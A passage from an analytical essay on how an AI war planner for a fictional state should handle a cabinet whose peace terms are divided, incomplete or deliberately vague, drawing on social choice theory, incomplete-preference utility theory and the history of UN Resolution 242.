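Combining the ministers' forecasts and costs separately gives another result. The middle estimate of the chance of winning is 75% and the middle cost is 15, so the bottom line would be 60. A planner that used it would reject an offer of 58, although two of the three ministers would accept that offer. Political theorists have studied this problem in courts and committees, where a majority's views on each part of a question can contradict the majority's view on the whole.

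In the last column, all three ministers adopt the planner's forecast of 60%. The majority line falls from 55 to 45, and the offer of 50 passes by two votes to one. The finance minister, who was previously the only one willing to accept the offer, now votes against it. That minister cares least about the costs of the war and had been willing to settle for 50 only because of a pessimistic forecast. The planner should show the cabinet this column before a vote, but it shouldn't replace the ministers' forecasts with its own, since they may have good reasons to distrust the planner's forecast.

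Majority rule also becomes less reliable when settlements differ on several issues. Suppose one package offers the most land, another a guarantee and a third the prisoners, and all three ministers prefer any of them to war.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Land | Guarantee | Prisoners |
| Foreign | Guarantee | Prisoners | Land |
| Defence | Prisoners | Land | Guarantee |

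Land beats the guarantee by two votes to one, the guarantee beats the prisoners, and the prisoners beat land. If the planner puts land against the guarantee first and then the winner against the prisoners, the prisoners win. If it starts with the guarantee against the prisoners, land wins. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid this problem without giving up some other reasonable requirement. The cabinet should therefore set the order of votes itself. Otherwise the planner could decide which peace Northland seeks by choosing that order.

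### Acting only where every preference agrees

The planner doesn't have to turn these disagreements into one number. The method for measuring preferences with gambles assumed that the president could compare any two options. Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), called this assumption "perhaps the most questionable" in utility theory. He thought a person might reasonably be unable to rank two complicated options.

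Being unable to rank two options is different from considering them equally good. Suppose the president can't choose between 45% of the province with a guarantee and 60% without one. If the president considered them equally good, adding one percentage point of land to either would make the president prefer it. If Southland adds the point and the president still can't choose, the president's preferences are incomplete.

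Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out the mathematics in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). If preferences meet the theory's other main conditions, a set of value scales U can represent them, and A is at least as good as B only when its average value is at least as high on every scale:

A ≽ B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U

As with the ministers' separate weights earlier, the planner should act when every admissible scale leads to the same decision and refer the decision when they differ. Suppose the cabinet can say only that a guarantee is worth between 5 and 40 points. As in the earlier scoring example, fighting on is expected to bring 60% of the province and an even chance of a guarantee, minus 10 points for the fighting. If a guarantee is worth w points, fighting on is worth 50 + w/2. An offer of s% of the province with a guarantee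 is worth s + w, so it is better than fighting on if s is above 50 − w/2. An offer without a guarantee is better if s is above 50 + w/2. The planner only needs to check w at 5 and 40, because both limits change steadily in between.

| Offer | Reject | Refer | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a guarantee | Below 30 | 30 to 47.5 | Above 47.5 |
| Without a guarantee | Below 52.5 | 52.5 to 70 | Above 70 |

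The planner can sort many offers correctly even though the cabinet hasn't agreed on what a guarantee is worth. The ministers can also see how much it would help to agree more closely. If they narrowed the value of a guarantee to between 15 and 25, the planner would refer offers with a guarantee only if they fell between 37.5 and 42.5.

If the planner treats "can't rank" as permission to choose either option, it could swap 46% with a guarantee for 60% without one, and later swap that for 45% with a guarantee. The president can't rank the options in either swap, but Northland ends up with a percentage point less than it started with. To prevent this, the planner should remember what it has given up and refuse anything plainly worse than an option it gave up.

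Ministers can also agree on an operation only because they expect different results from it. Suppose they all support bombing Southland's ministry of defence, one expecting it to bring Southland to the table within a week and another expecting it to make talks impossible. At least one of them will regret it. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". The planner should therefore check that the ministers would still agree if they all used the same forecast.

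Deciding which scales to allow is itself a political choice. If one minister insists that a guarantee might be worth nothing and another that it might be worth 100 points, the planner will refer offers from 0 to 50 that include a guarantee and offers from 50 to 100 that don't, which together cover nearly everything Southland is likely to propose.

### Resolution 242 and the uses of vagueness

Northland's coalition may not want to give even a range, because it chose the words "a just settlement" to hide the gap between its parties' minimums of 35 and 60. Diplomats call such wording "constructive ambiguity", a term usually credited to Henry Kissinger. The best-known example is UN Security Council Resolution 242.

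The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242 unanimously on 22 November 1967, five months after Israel captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. The resolution calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and for every state in the area to be able to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories", and Israel took this to mean that it could keep some of them. Arab governments disagreed, citing the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war, and the French version, "des territoires occupés", which can mean "the occupied territories".

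The omission was deliberate. The Soviet Union pressed for wording that required full withdrawal, and Britain and the United States refused. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who presented the text, told the Council that delegations could speak for their own interpretations but only the resolution would bind them. Israel, Egypt and Jordan all accepted it, though they could hardly have agreed on a version that said "all" or "some".

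Vagueness also helped hold Israel's government together. Menachem Begin, who opposed giving up the West Bank, served in a national unity cabinet under Golda Meir. In the summer of 1970 the cabinet accepted an American initiative that openly committed Israel to withdrawal under Resolution 242, and Begin's party left the government.

A leader who hasn't announced a limit has more room to retreat from it. As prime minister, Begin signed a peace treaty in 1979 that returned all of Sinai to Egypt. Israelis who wanted to keep the West Bank could argue that leaving Sinai satisfied UN Security Council Resolution 242.

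The vague wording of UN Security Council Resolution 242 delayed a settlement. The UN's envoy, Gunnar Jarring, spent years trying to turn the resolution into an agreement, but Egypt wanted a commitment to full withdrawal and Israel wouldn't give one. They fought again in October 1973, and the West Bank and the Golan Heights are still in dispute. But a precise text would probably have failed in 1967, so it is unfair to blame the wording for all of this.

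The American memorandum with Iran was also vague on the hardest issues, but it collapsed after three weeks. This may be partly because people had to act on the vague terms so soon. No army had to withdraw the morning after Resolution 242 passed, whereas ships were sailing in the strait within days of the memorandum, and Iranian patrols had to let them through or stop them. Other disputes and attacks also contributed to the collapse, but a planner could still usefully warn Northland's cabinet when a vague clause will require soldiers to choose an interpretation the next day.

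### Whether the planner chooses a line anyway

A sceptic might say that a bottom line can't stay vague once a machine has to act. Southland has offered 50, and the planner has to decide whether Monday's offensive goes ahead. If it attacks, it acts as if Northland's minimum were above 50, and if it stops, as if the minimum were 50 or less. On this argument, leaving the field empty only hides who made the choice, possibly an engineer who set a default two years earlier.

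Leaving a bottom line unspecified risks a hidden default, because software that needs a number will use one anyway, perhaps zero or a score left over from training, such as the −1 for failed talks in Sengupta and colleagues' work.

But the rest of the argument is too strong. If a planner attacks when the offer is 50, its minimum could be 51 or 70. It could even be 45, if the planner hopes that the attack will produce a better offer. A planner can also act consistently without having a single bottom line. The river crossing, for example, would gain 5 points and cost 900 lives. Suppose the cabinet values those lives at somewhere between 3 and 8 points, and the planner acts only when acting is better at every value in that range. It won't attack the crossing, and if Northland already held it, the planner wouldn't abandon it to save 900 lives either. It would make the same choices if the crossing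 were worth 4 points or 7, and no single value for the lives explains all those decisions.

Soldiers die while the planner waits for the cabinet to settle its bottom line, so the cabinet has to choose what happens in the meantime and put that choice on record as its own. It could, for example, hold the present line without new offensives. Ministers should know that this default favours keeping ground over gaining it.

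### What ranges, blanks and referrals cost

Northland's coalition could give the planner a range of 35 to 60, or leave the field blank and require the planner to refer every offer to the coalition. In the table, the coalition takes four days to answer when its parties agree and three weeks when they don't. The first row shows a planner that guesses a single number.

| Instruction | Offer of 30 | Offer of 50 | Offer of 65 |
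|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of 48 | Rejects at once | Accepts at once | Accepts at once |
| Range of 35 to 60 | Rejects at once | Refers, 3 weeks | Accepts at once |
| Blank | Refers, 4 days | Refers, 3 weeks | Refers, 4 days |

Suppose 150 Northland soldiers die each day. A delay adds deaths only if the offer is eventually accepted, since otherwise the fighting would have continued anyway. For the offer of 65, the blank causes 600 deaths by delaying an answer that both parties would have given at once. For the offer of 50, the range and the blank could each cause 3,150 deaths.

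Guessing avoids the delay but may get the answer wrong. At the earlier rate of 1,000 lives to one point of the province, three weeks of fighting is equivalent to losing about 3 points. If the coalition would have decided after its argument to hold out for 55, accepting 50 loses 5 points. On these figures, referral is better if the chance that the coalition would refuse is above about 39%. This calculation omits the risk that Southland withdraws its offer during the three weeks, which would weaken the case for referral, and the risk that parliament rejects a peace the coalition never chose, which would weaken the case for guessing.

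If the cabinet keeps the authority to accept every settlement, as it probably should, the range will save time on operations but not on peace offers that should be accepted. The planner can launch operations that are worthwhile at both ends of the range and drop those that are worthwhile at neither. If it refers the rest to the cabinet, the opportunity may pass before the cabinet decides. For example, if the river crossing will be undefended for only two weeks, a three-week cabinet debate would have the same effect as refusing the operation.

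Leaving one term blank does less harm than leaving the whole settlement blank. If the coalition can't agree on what it promised the prisoners' families, the planner can still judge offers about land, and it needs to ask about the prisoners only when the answer would change its judgment of an offer. The specification should label each blank as undecided, disputed or deliberately vague, because an undecided president may welcome help in thinking the term through, while ministers who dispute it need to agree on a voting rule.

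When a bottom line is deliberately vague, the wording of the referral matters most. If the planner asks "What is your minimum?", the coalition's parties have to compare 60 with 35. If it asks "Will you accept this offer of 50?", both can say yes for their own reasons, much as the War Cabinet turned down an approach to Italy without agreeing on what terms it would take. But the planner can't ask many such questions, because seven yes-or-no answers were enough to expose Northland's limit to Southland and would expose the coalition's limit to its own members just as quickly. The planner should therefore ask the coalition only about real offers and keep hypothetical questions for a president who wants help deciding.
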